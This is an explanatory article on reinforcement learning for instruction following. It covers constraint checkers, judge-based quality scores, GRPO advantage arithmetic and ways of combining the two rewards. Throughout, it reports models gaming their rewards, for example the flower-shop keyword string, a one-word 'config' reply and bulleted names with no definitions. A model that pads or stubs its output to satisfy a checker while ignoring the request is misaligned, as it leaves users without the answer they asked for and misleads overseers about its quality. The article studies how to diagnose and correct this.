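# Combining constraint checkers with response-quality scores in reinforcement learning

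## Constraint checkers, quality scores and the problem of literal compliance

Constraint checkers and quality scores are two kinds of automatic grade that developers use when they train language models to follow instructions. A constraint checker is a short program that returns 1 if a response satisfies a stated rule, such as a minimum word count, and 0 if it does not. A quality score is an estimate, normally from a second neural network, of how well the response answers the user's request. Checkers take little compute, and their results leave little room for dispute. Since late 2024, developers have used these results directly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to produce the ones that score well. Models trained on checker results alone get much better at obeying rules but often get worse at answering the question.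 Developers usually address this by adding a quality score to the reward. Engineers have not settled how to combine the two or what to do when the model learns to exploit the quality score as well, and the literature on these questions is small and recent.

### Requests, constraints and checkers

These prompts have two parts, a request and one or more constraints. The request states the task, such as summarising an article or explaining a function. The constraints are conditions that the response must meet whatever the task is, such as using at least 300 words, avoiding commas or including the word "time". Users do write such prompts, but the ones in training sets are mostly assembled automatically. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) took instructions from a public dataset and appended one or more constraints from a fixed list, using a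 table of known conflicts to avoid contradictory pairs. The constraints are chosen without regard to the request, so a question about physics may come with a requirement to put an emoji after every sentence.

The checker for "at least 300 words" splits the response into words, counts them and compares the count with 300. It doesn't use the request, so 300 words on the wrong subject pass, as do 300 copies of one word. Literal compliance means satisfying the wording of a constraint in this way without doing what the user asked for.

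Code can check hard constraints, such as a word count or a banned letter, but soft ones, such as "write in a friendly tone", require a judgement of meaning. *VerIF* (2025), a training method for instruction following, checks hard constraints with code and soft ones with a large reasoning model, then averages the 0-or-1 verdicts. Including soft constraints lets developers enforce a wider range of rules, but the verdicts still measure only whether a reply meets its constraints, and a friendly reply can be entirely wrong.

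### IFEval and IFBench

Most of the constraints and scores in this literature come from two benchmarks. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which has 541 prompts and 25 types of checkable constraint. The types cover keywords, response language, length, letter case, punctuation, fixed openings and endings, and formats such as JSON or an exact number of bullet points. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and wants the answer in fewer than 487 words, a limit that is unlikely to make the answer worse.

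Even simple checks have edge cases. If the user wants an email to end with a certain postscript and the model sets the postscript in bold, a plain string match fails because of the asterisks. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two figures. Strict accuracy tests the response as it stands. Loose accuracy also tests versions with the bold and italic marks, the first line ("Sure, here it is:") or the last line removed, alone and in combination, and counts the constraint as met if any version passes. This avoids failing responses for harmless additions but allows some false passes, since cutting a line can bring an overlong response under its word limit.

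By 2025 IFEval no longer distinguished between models. Pyatkin and colleagues note that models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%. They suspected that developers had trained on IFEval's 25 constraint types, and built IFBench to test this. It has 58 new types and 300 prompts, which add constraints to held-out requests from WildChat, a log of real chatbot conversations. Some of the constraints are ordinary, while others are closer to puzzles, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, using only words whose lengths are prime numbers, or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The same group also wrote IFTrain, a set of 29 constraint types for training that do not overlap with those in IFBench.

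A few IFBench items belong to a "custom" group in which the task and the constraint are the same, such as counting from 10 to 50 and printing only multiples of 7. The checker tests the answer itself on these items, but on the rest of the benchmark it tests only the constraints added to the task.

### Scoring the answer itself

Developers have two common ways to grade what the checker leaves out. A reward model is a network trained to score new responses using pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade responses. Pyatkin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge and told it to return an integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. They removed the constraints from the prompt before the judge saw it, so that the grade would reflect only how well the response met the rest of the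 request.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measure this trade-off with two scores. Constraint Satisfaction is the percentage of IFBench prompts whose constraints the response meets under the loose criterion. Response Quality is a 1-to-10 grade, from the same judge prompt, for how well the response answers the request. For released models, they averaged the grades from three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). For the models they trained, they mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

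The judge prompt also tells the judge to weigh "how well it conforms to the constraints", although the judge can no longer see the constraints. The judge may therefore mark a response down for an oddity that the user asked for. For example, one IFBench constraint requires every Nth word to be in French, and a response that obeys it will look broken to a reader who sees only the request without the constraint.

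### How GRPO turns scores into training

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities according to a score for the finished text. Most work on constraints uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on models for mathematical reasoning. GRPO follows five steps for each prompt.

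1. Sample a group of responses from the current model. DeepSeekMath drew 64 per question; Pyatkin and colleagues drew 16 in their main runs, Yoon and colleagues 8.
2. Score each response, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \delta}$$

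5. Update the model so that the tokens of responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those of responses with a negative advantage less so.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the update does not distinguish the sentences that raised the score from the rest. Two mechanisms limit how far the last step changes the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that clipping stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved past a set ratio in the intended direction. A second term penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy, usually the base policy (the model before this round of training). In the account of GRPO in *OR Else* (2026), a small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero when all the scores in a group are the same.

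If two of eight responses pass a single constraint, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so normalisation gives each pass an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage rises to +2.65. The rarer a pass is, the more strongly training pushes the model towards that particular response, including features unrelated to the constraint. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, however much the responses differ in quality.

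Normalization also removes the scale of the rewards. If half of a group scores 1 and the other half 0, the advantages are +1 and −1. They are the same if half scores 1.1 and the other half 1.0 (ignoring $\delta$). A quality bonus that looks negligible next to the main reward can therefore determine the whole update on any prompt where every response gets the same main reward, so the bonus's nominal size is a poor guide to its influence.

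### A reward made of checkers

*Tulu 3* (November 2024), a report on an open recipe for post-training, introduced the idea of replacing the reward model's score with a checker's verdict. It called the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and applied it to mathematics problems with known answers and to requests with IFEval constraints. Comparing the final number in a solution with the correct number tests whether the model did the task, whereas counting commas tests only whether it followed a constraint. *Tulu 3* already noted this problem and included examples of overoptimisation on prompts with constraints in an appendix.

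Pyatkin and colleagues made this into a method of its own, IF-RLVR, with GRPO as the algorithm and up to six constraints on a prompt. Their reward for a response is a weighted sum over the $n$ constraints:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \cdot m_i \cdot w_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the checker's verdict on constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that the developer sets. Yoon and colleagues count every constraint equally and use the share of constraints met, $\frac{1}{n}\sum v_i$, as the reward, so a response that meets three of four constraints gets 0.75. Neither formula includes a term for how well the response answers the request.

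### The flower shop

Pyatkin and colleagues give an example of where this can lead. The request is a school algebra problem about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells a fixed number of extra pots for every one-yuan price cut. The task is to find the cut that gives the highest daily profit, and to calculate that profit. The prompt then adds four constraints: use the word "interview" at least five times, write at least 972 words, include the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six sections in markdown.

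The trained model's response repeats the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder", "interview" and "interview" in bold. It contains no algebra and no price, but it satisfies the constraints efficiently. Each cycle includes every keyword, the second "interview" brings that word's count to five sooner, the bold type meets the highlighting constraint, and adding more cycles meets the length constraint.

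Meeting the constraints is much harder for a model that answers honestly. The solution takes perhaps a hundred words, so the model must pad it to almost ten times that length, find some reason to mention shoulders and interviews, and still keep count. The table below applies GRPO's arithmetic to a group of four responses to this prompt, using invented numbers and taking the share of constraints met as the reward.

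| Response | Constraints met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem, meets everything | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| Solves the problem, too short | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| Solves the problem, too short, no highlights | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | −1.51 |
| Repeats the keywords in bold | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | +0.90 |

Training reinforces the string of keywords as strongly as the complete answer, and makes two correct solutions less likely. Over thousands of prompts it favours the keywords even more, because the answer in the first row is rare and needs a different solution each time, while the trick in the last row works for any request. This reward gives the model no reason to prefer the algebra. The fault is in the reward, since the optimiser found the easiest text that gets the full score.

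The easiest way to pass a checker depends on the constraint. Requirements for more words, keywords or highlights produce padding, while limits and format rules tend to produce stubs. Yoon and colleagues show a prompt that asks for definitions of four musical forms as a list, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The checker-trained model returned the four names, each after "!?!?", and no definitions. Stubs can become the norm. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on IFTrain, and its median answer shrank from 114 words to 18.

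### When the constraint itself spoils the answer

A response can score high on constraints and low on quality without gaming the checker, because some constraints leave no room for a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. No such sentence will be the best summary of anything, and a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word has the same problem. They checked the benchmark by hand to remove prompts where a model could satisfy only the request or only the constraint, but their published list still includes a constraint type that reads "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests" and another that tells the model to repeat the request with one word changed and not to answer it. IFTrain has similar ones. A response that follows these constraints perfectly should get full marks from the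 checker and a grade near the bottom of the scale from a judge who reads only the request.

Milder constraints also reduce response quality. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested two off-the-shelf chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, under trivial bans such as no commas, no bullet points or no "the". The models complied 93.7% and 95.6% of the time on average, but the quality of the compliant responses fell sharply. Llama avoided colons only 65.8% of the time because it kept writing headings like "Step 1:", which the paper takes as a sign that the model relies on formatting templates it learned in training. If so, banning part of a template may make answers worse even when the model isn't gaming the constraint.

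The effect of training is easier to see when the constraint is held fixed. One IFBench prompt in Yoon and colleagues' paper asks what a piece of code does and forbids using any word more than five times. The base policy explained the code in three sentences, passed the check and scored 7 out of 10. After training on checkers alone, the model responded only with "config", which also passed but scored 1. The base policy's response shows that the constraint allowed a much better answer. Across five model settings, on prompts where the response passed both before and after checker-only training, Response Quality fell by 1.26 points on average. The constraints were the same before and after, so the training is the most likely cause of the drop.

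## Tests of released models: do high constraint scores hide poor answers?

The one-word answer "config" came from a small model that researchers had trained on checkers alone. Commercial developers mix many kinds of training, so their models may not behave this way. Yoon and colleagues looked for the same pattern in released models. They ran frontier models (leading companies' strongest released models) on IFBench and graded the responses for both compliance and quality. They also compared three pairs of checkpoints (saved versions) of the open model OLMo 3, from before and after reinforcement learning. Both comparisons are observational, because Yoon and colleagues did not control how developers trained the models.

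### Frontier models with and without the constraint

Yoon and colleagues collected each model's answers to the IFBench requests with and without the constraint. The checker decided whether a response met its constraint, and the panel of three LLM judges graded how well it answered the request. The answers without the constraint are a baseline for how well the model can handle each request.

In the main example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, scored 9.33 out of 10 on a request without its constraint. With the constraint attached, it scored 2.00 and got full credit from the checker. If each of the three judges gave one whole-number grade, none gave the unconstrained answer less than 8 or the constrained one more than 4, so the drop doesn't come from one harsh judge. It can't come from a lack of knowledge either, since the model answered the request well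 without the constraint. But a single example can't show how often this happens. Some IFBench constraints rule out an answer altogether, and for those a grade of about 2 would be right.

The frontier models with higher Constraint Satisfaction tended to have lower Response Quality. Yoon and colleagues chart the per-model scores but do not list them, so it is hard to say exactly how strong the trend is.

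The obvious reading is that some models have learned to put the constraint ahead of the answer. But the trend could also appear if no model did anything of the kind. Suppose every model writes an answer worth 9 when it ignores a constraint and one worth 7 when it obeys and does its honest best. A model that obeys 55% of the time will average 7.9, and one that obeys 83% of the time will average 7.3. The second model looks worse at answering, although the two are equally good and equally honest. It simply pays the cost of obeying more often. (The grades are invented, but 55% and 83% are close to the lowest and highest scores of well-known models on a public IFBench leaderboard.)

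So a lot depends on how much quality an honest response has to give up to meet the constraints. The judge prompt increases this loss because its criteria include depth and creativity, and a tight word limit leaves little room for either. As the previous section described, two ordinary chat models also lost quality under constraints as trivial as a ban on commas.

Yoon and colleagues' own training runs give a rough estimate of how much learning to obey constraints lowers answer quality. They looked at prompts where a small model failed the constraint before training and passed it afterwards. On those prompts, Response Quality fell by 2.05 points on average when they trained on checkers alone. It fell by only 0.28, with a spread of 0.47 across five model settings, when they added a bonus for text that would be a plausible reply to the request. This suggests that models can learn to obey many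 of these constraints with little loss of quality. The estimate may be too low for IFBench as a whole, though, because the models trained with the bonus passed fewer prompts than the checker-only models and may have learned mainly the constraints that affect quality least.

The frontier comparison is good evidence that a response can get full marks from the checker and still be a bad answer, but weaker evidence that the models at the top of the benchmark got there by neglecting the request. A fairer test would compare two models only on prompts where both pass the checker, so that any loss of quality from meeting the constraint affects both.

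### Three OLMo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning

Frontier models differ in size, data and every stage of training, any of which could explain a difference in scores. OLMo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also led the work on IFBench, allows a closer comparison. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the intermediate checkpoints from each stage as well as the final models. After pretraining, the models are trained on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally with reinforcement learning.

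Yoon and colleagues compared the DPO checkpoints of three such models with the versions after reinforcement learning. The later versions met more constraints, but their responses got lower grades. The two checkpoints in each pair share their architecture, pretraining and earlier fine-tuning, so the last stage of training is the natural explanation for the difference.

The responses also became less likely given the request without its constraint. This measure needs no judge, because a language model reads that request followed by the response, and the score is the average log probability it assigns to the response's tokens. Sensible replies score a little below zero, and text that has little to do with the request scores far lower.

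In one example from Yoon and colleagues' own training runs, the prompt asked for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The base policy wrote eleven sentences, which scored −1.25, or a typical probability of about 29% per token. After training on checkers alone, the model wrote only one sentence of physics and a statement that every sentence ends with an emoji. That response scored −5.05, or about 0.6% per token, and the judge's grade fell from 5 to 2. The base policy's answer was also full of emojis and still scored well, so obeying this constraint doesn't make a reply implausible.

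Because the likelihood doesn't depend on a judge's taste, it supports the finding that the OLMo 3 responses moved away from what the user asked. But like the judges, it ignores the constraint. The judges would probably mark down an honest answer with every Nth word in French, and that answer is also an improbable reply to the request without the constraint. If reinforcement learning made the models obey more constraints of this sort, both the likelihood and the judges' scores would fall without any gaming.

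OLMo 3's reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code and general chat as well as constraints, so Yoon and colleagues can't attribute the drop to the checkers alone. Training on mathematics or code might have made the models write worse, for instance.

### Did the models get worse at answering in general?

One way to test that possibility is to use prompts with no added constraints. AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark of ordinary requests. An LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes an unrelated open model, retests the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think model at each stage. Pyatkin and colleagues give the same two scores for Tulu 3, an earlier Ai2 model, after checker-only training and after the mixed training in its original recipe. The table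 shows each model's scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Starting checkpoint | What the training covered | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | Constraints only | 81.1 → 92.2 | 33.5 → 21.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | Mathematics and constraints | 81.1 → 82.4 | 33.5 → 34.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think, after DPO | Mathematics, code, constraints and chat | 77.3 → 90.4 | 45.2 → 51.4 |

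OLMo 3 gained 13 points on IFEval, slightly more than Tulu 3 gained from checkers alone, and its ordinary answers improved, so reinforcement learning is unlikely to have damaged its writing across the board. If the models in Yoon and colleagues' pairs behaved the same way, their loss of quality must come from how they handle prompts with constraints. They may have learned to sacrifice answer quality on those prompts, or they may follow constraints more often and so more often lose the quality that following a constraint itself takes away. AlpacaEval can't distinguish these explanations because its prompts contain no added constraints.

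In the checker-only run, by contrast, Tulu 3 lost more than a third of its score on AlpacaEval, whose prompts were unrelated to the training constraints. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely changed (84.3 to 83.2). Pyatkin and colleagues call the harm to AlpacaEval slight, but a 12-point fall seems larger than that. They propose combining the constraint reward with rewards for other tasks, such as chat. OLMo 3's recipe does this, and the retest is encouraging, at least for ordinary requests.

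Comparisons between models also change when the quality score comes from ordinary prompts. Ettinger and colleagues list IFBench scores and length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores for nine open models. The correlation between the two, calculated from their figures, is about +0.6. This isn't surprising, since newer models tend to be better at both. Still, it means a high constraint score is not, in general, a sign of a poor chat model. Yoon and colleagues found a negative relationship, but it is narrower because both scores come from responses to prompts with constraints, whether or not those responses pass the check.

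Their own 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3.1 Think, has the highest IFBench score of the nine, at 68.1, but scores 69.1 on AlpacaEval. Three Qwen models of the same size score lower on IFBench, from 36.7 to 55.1, but higher on AlpacaEval, from 75.6 to 81.9. The table doesn't show whether OLMo's responses that met the IFBench constraints were also good answers.

### What public leaderboards report

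The public IFBench leaderboards have the same gap. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models independently of their developers, added IFBench in 2025 to its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench in version 4.1, announced on 16 June as a shift towards agentic tasks (longer jobs that take a model many steps). The company still runs IFBench on new models and publishes the results separately.

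In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed scores based on five responses to each of 294 IFBench prompts. The benchmark's own code checks the responses under the loose criterion, and the published score is the share that pass. Grok 4.3 ranked first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The page also has charts of cost, speed and token use, but no grade for answer quality. Liquid AI's *IFBench* results, which cover compressed versions of models, also consist of a loose pass rate, from five attempts at each of 300 prompts.

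Without a grade for response quality, differences between models' constraint scores are hard to interpret. In Artificial Analysis scores that Ai2 published in May 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 all had 57 points on the Intelligence Index. On IFBench, the first two scored 73.9% and 77.1%, while the leading Claude models, including Opus 4.7, scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis said the two rankings differ because instruction following overlaps little with coding and tool use, where laboratories concentrate their training.

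He may well be right, but a model could also score low because it favours the request over the constraint when the two conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues saw this with their tiramisu prompt, which forbids repeating any word. Many models prioritised the recipe, while models trained on checkers tended to prioritise the constraint. A pass rate counts a good recipe with one repeated word as a failure and a useless string of unique words as a success. The scores therefore don't show how much of the 20-point gap comes from models that can't follow the constraint and how much comes from models that break it to give a better answer.

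Artificial Analysis combines different kinds of grade on other benchmarks. On its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, work that meets every criterion still scores zero if it contains a serious hallucination. Another benchmark, AA-Briefcase, combines pass/fail checks with judges' comparisons of how good the analysis is. A similar grade for IFBench would take fairly little computation, since having three judges grade each of a model's 1,470 responses would require 4,410 short calls. Until someone publishes such a grade, a developer who chose between OLMo 3 checkpoints by IFBench score would pick the reinforcement-learned version every time and would not see that its answers had got worse.

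## What each way of combining the two scores rewards

GRPO compares the responses in a group by a single reward, so a developer who wants answer quality to count in training has to combine the constraint check and the quality score into one number. The developer can add the two, multiply them, or count one only when the other is high enough. These rules differ in which bad responses they reinforce.

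### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has one constraint and the model samples four responses. V is the checker's verdict and S is a quality score from 0 to 1. The scores are invented.

| Response | V | S |
|---|---|---|
| A: a list of keywords | 1 | 0.3 |
| B: a full answer that meets the constraint | 1 | 0.8 |
| C: a full answer that misses the constraint | 0 | 0.9 |
| D: an off-topic reply | 0 | 0.2 |

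Most users would probably rank these B, C, A, D. But for a user whose program crashes on the wrong format, C is worth no more than D.

The next table gives the reward for each response under nine rules, and the advantage GRPO computes from that reward. Where a rule has a cut-off for S, it is 0.5.

| Rule | Rewards (A, B, C, D) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone: V | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
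| Weighted sum: V + 0.1S | 1.03, 1.08, 0.09, 0.02 | +0.95 | +1.05 | −0.93 | −1.07 |
| Weighted sum: V + S | 1.3, 1.8, 0.9, 0.2 | +0.43 | +1.28 | −0.26 | −1.45 |
| Weighted sum: V + 2S | 1.6, 2.6, 1.8, 0.4 | 0.00 | +1.27 | +0.25 | −1.52 |
| Gated sum: V + S if V = 1, else 0 | 1.3, 1.8, 0, 0 | +0.66 | +1.29 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| Gated bonus: +0.1 if S is above the cut-off | 1, 1.1, 0, 0 | +0.90 | +1.09 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
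| Gated bonus and penalty: +1 above the cut-off, −0.5 below | 0.5, 2, 0, 0 | −0.15 | +1.68 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| Product: V × S | 0.3, 0.8, 0, 0 | +0.08 | +1.61 | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| Reversed gate: S, plus V if S is above the cut-off | 0.3, 1.8, 0.9, 0.2 | −0.79 | +1.57 | +0.16 | −0.94 |

In a weighted sum, V + wS, the weight w sets how much quality counts relative to passing the check. C loses 1 point to A for failing the check and gains 0.6w for its better answer, so it earns more than A only if w exceeds about 1.67. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so its thresholds are slightly different. It starts to reinforce C once w exceeds 1.43 but doesn't discourage A until w exceeds 2. Above 10, C earns more than even B, and the model does best by ignoring the constraint. The useful range is wide in this group, but it changes with the scores. If a lenient judge gave A's keyword list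 0.6, C would need a weight above 3.33 to beat it.

Under a gate, C gets no reward however good it is, because no quality score, whether deserved or faked, can make up for a failed check. As a result, training discourages a full answer with one comma too many as strongly as an off-topic reply.

A gate does little to discourage A, the keyword list. In the gated sum with weight w, A's reward is 1 + 0.3w, while the group average is only 0.5 + 0.275w because C and D score zero, so A stays above average at every weight. As w grows, the gated sum approaches the product, where A's advantage is still slightly positive. With the fixed bonus of 0.1, GRPO reinforces A almost as strongly as the good answer, with advantages of +0.90 and +1.09.

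A penalty changes this. The rule with +1 and −0.5, which Pyatkin and colleagues used with a reward model, is the only gated rule in the table that discourages A. With a bonus b and a penalty p, A's advantage in this group is negative when b + 3p > 2, so a point of penalty lowers it three times as much as a point of bonus. But p should stay below 1, because with a larger penalty A would earn less than C and D, and a model that couldn't write a good compliant answer would do better by breaking the constraint.

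### What a cut-off and a product do with odd quality scores

The effect of the fixed bonus depends on the cut-off. At 0.25, A and B both get the bonus, and at 0.85 neither does. In both cases, the advantages are the same as with the check alone. Between those cut-offs, the bonus is the same for a decent answer as for an excellent one.

That coarseness is useful when the model learns to fool the quality score. A reward model's scores can exceed 1, so suppose A contains a phrase that earns a score of 3. Under the product, the four rewards become 3, 0.8, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1.67, −0.12, −0.77 and −0.77, so training discourages the good answer, B. With the fixed bonus, A would earn the same 1.1 as B.

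Reward models can also return negative scores, and a product can then give a passing response a lower reward than a failing one. If A passed the check and scored −2, its reward would be −2, below the 0 that C and D get for failing. The developer has to shift or squash the scores to prevent this.

### Making the check conditional on quality

In the last row of the table, the check counts only if the answer is good enough. The advantages follow the order most users would choose, and the keyword list does almost as badly as the off-topic reply. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, tested this kind of ordering on mathematics problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Length was the easier target. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the model broke the limit, so it didn't make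 the model prioritize correctness.

Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. On AIME, a set of competition problems, accuracy under GRPO rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. The untrained model had scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its answers over the limit. The researchers recommend making the easier reward conditional on the harder one. In constraint training, passing the check is usually easier than answering well, so the ordinary gate makes the harder reward conditional on the easier one.

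The comparison is limited because a program can check the answer to a competition problem, but nothing can check S in the same way. With a reversed gate, if a judge wrongly gives B a 0.4, B also loses its reward for meeting the constraint. Compared with the ordinary gate, the reversed gate lets the less reliable score cancel the other, but that score is the one that measures what the user wanted.

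### Several constraints and partial credit

Training prompts often have several constraints. All-or-nothing credit sets V to 1 only if a response meets all of them, while fractional credit gives credit for the share it meets. In the flower-shop group described earlier, fractional credit gave the two incomplete solutions advantages of −0.30 and −1.51. All-or-nothing credit would give both −1.00, so the near miss would be penalized much more.

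All-or-nothing credit also gives the model nothing to learn from in many groups of responses. Suppose each response has a 50% chance of meeting each of five constraints, independently. Only 3% of responses will meet all five, and 78% of groups of eight will contain no response that does.

But fractional credit weakens the gate. Pyatkin and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both allow the quality bonus whenever the checker reward is above zero, so a response that meets one constraint out of four can collect it. Suppose a good answer meets one of four constraints and a keyword list meets all four, under the rule with +1 and −0.5. If V is the fraction of constraints met, the good answer earns 1.25 and the list earns 0.5. If V is the number met, they earn 2 and 3.5. Dividing by the number of constraints therefore changes which response the rule prefers.

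With a small bonus, the list scores higher either way. Under fractional credit, a good answer that meets three of the four constraints gets 0.85 with a bonus of 0.1, still below the list's 1.00. The good answer would score higher only if the bonus were larger than the share of constraints it missed.

### How GRPO changes the weight

The advantages in the table are for a group in which half the responses pass. The same bonus can have a very different effect in other groups, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which normally comes mostly from the checker's verdicts.

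Suppose four of eight responses are good and four are empty, with a gated bonus of 0.1 for the good ones. If one of the empty responses fails the check, the good ones get +0.50, the three empty ones that pass get +0.21 and the failure gets −2.62. If it passes too, the good ones get +1 and all four empty ones get −1, so one extra pass turns a mild reward for the other three empty responses into a strong penalty.

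The bonus therefore matters more as the model gets better at passing. If each response passes independently half the time, all eight in a group pass 0.4% of the time. At a 90% pass rate, they all pass 43% of the time. In practice, prompts vary widely in difficulty, so easy ones produce all-pass groups early on and hard ones may never do so. With a small gated bonus, the model can learn a shortcut on a hard prompt, and the bonus only starts to correct it after nearly every response passes. By then, the model may rarely produce a full answer to that prompt.

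Results from Yoon and colleagues fit this account. They varied their bonus for plausible text from 0.001 to 1.0 on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and Response Quality held up at every size. When they removed the lower limit on plausibility, so that improbable text could also receive the bonus, quality fell to 2.16, the same as with checkers alone. Even the 0.001 bonus must therefore have affected training. It probably did so through groups where the verdicts tied, since a difference of 0.001 is negligible in a group with mixed verdicts.

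A developer can avoid the rescaling by subtracting the group mean without dividing. A bonus of 0.1 then stays small in every group. In the all-pass group above, the good answers would get +0.05 and the empty ones −0.05. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, and DeepSeek-V3.2 both do this, according to Liu and colleagues, who tried it while training a model to call software tools. They rewarded correct calls on a scale from −3 to 3 and the right format with 0 or 1. With the division, 76% of the trained model's outputs had the correct format. Without it, none did, although average accuracy hardly changed (29.3% against 30.2%). The division had probably been amplifying the format reward, which has a sixth of the range, in groups where the correctness scores tied. The experiment used only one 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it suggests that a developer who drops the division should expect to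 raise the quality weight.

Weighted sums are also unstable when the two scores pull in opposite directions. Suppose a group contains only responses like A and C, which is plausible for a constraint that gets in the way of the answer. At w = 1.6, A earns 1.48 and C earns 1.44. At w = 1.7, A earns 1.51 and C earns 1.53. GRPO divides these small gaps by the group's standard deviation, so with equal numbers of each response, the small change in weight moves A's advantage from +1 to −1. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the general effect, in which the spread of the sum can shrink towards zero when two rewards move against each other, and noise then produces large advantages.

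### Normalising each score separately

Liu and colleagues propose normalising each reward separately before adding them, then rescaling the sums across the whole batch. Their simplest case has two responses and two 0-or-1 rewards. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. Normalising the rewards separately gives twice the advantage for earning both. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that GRPO can't distinguish two responses with the same total once the rewards are summed. At w = 2, for example, a failed response with a quality score of 0.8 would get 1.6, the same as the keyword list.

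Applied to the four responses with equal weights, and before the batch step, separate normalisation gives A +0.18, B +1.82, C +0.15 and D −2.15. This is equivalent to a raw weight of about 1.64 on S, because the verdicts in this group are 1.64 times as spread out as the quality scores. The method sets that weight automatically, which helps when the scores have very different scales. *Two is better than one* (2026) measured the effect of mismatched scales in its training method, which adds one signal between 0 and 1 to another whose scale depends on vocabulary size. When the signals were combined before normalisation, one dominated the training gradient by roughly a factor of ten. A raw reward-model score added to a 0-or-1 check could do the same.

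If every response passes, the check's normalised score is zero and the quality score decides the direction of the update. The size of the update still depends on the quality weight because the last rescaling covers the whole batch, whereas plain GRPO would cancel that weight. But normalising the quality score separately also enlarges meaningless differences. If a judge gives eight equally good answers seven 7s and one 8, the 8 becomes +2.65 before weighting.

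### Learning the weight from a target

Constrained optimisation replaces the fixed weight with a target. For example, the developer might ask for the highest average quality with a pass rate of at least c:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[S] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[V] \ge c$$

Safety training uses the same form. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the version by Dai and colleagues (2023) as its standard, which maximises helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a threshold. The usual method, Lagrangian relaxation, replaces the condition with a multiplier λ, giving each response the reward S + λV. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) sets out a version for GRPO. The multiplier starts at zero, and each training step has four parts:

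1. Sample responses and compute separate advantages for the main objective and the constraint.
2. Raise the multiplier if the constraint's average reward is below target and lower it if it is above, without letting it go below zero: λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − mean V)), where η is a step size.
3. Add the two advantages, with the constraint's multiplied by λ.
4. Update the model.

In the four-response example, using raw rewards, C scores highest while λ is below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.6 the ranking is B, C, A, D, which most users would choose. Above 0.6 the keyword list (A) beats the full answer that misses the constraint (C). If the target pass rate is 0.8, the model's pass rate stays at 0.5 and η is 0.1, then λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.03 at each step. It enters the range between 0.1 and 0.6 at the fourth step and leaves it at the twenty-first.

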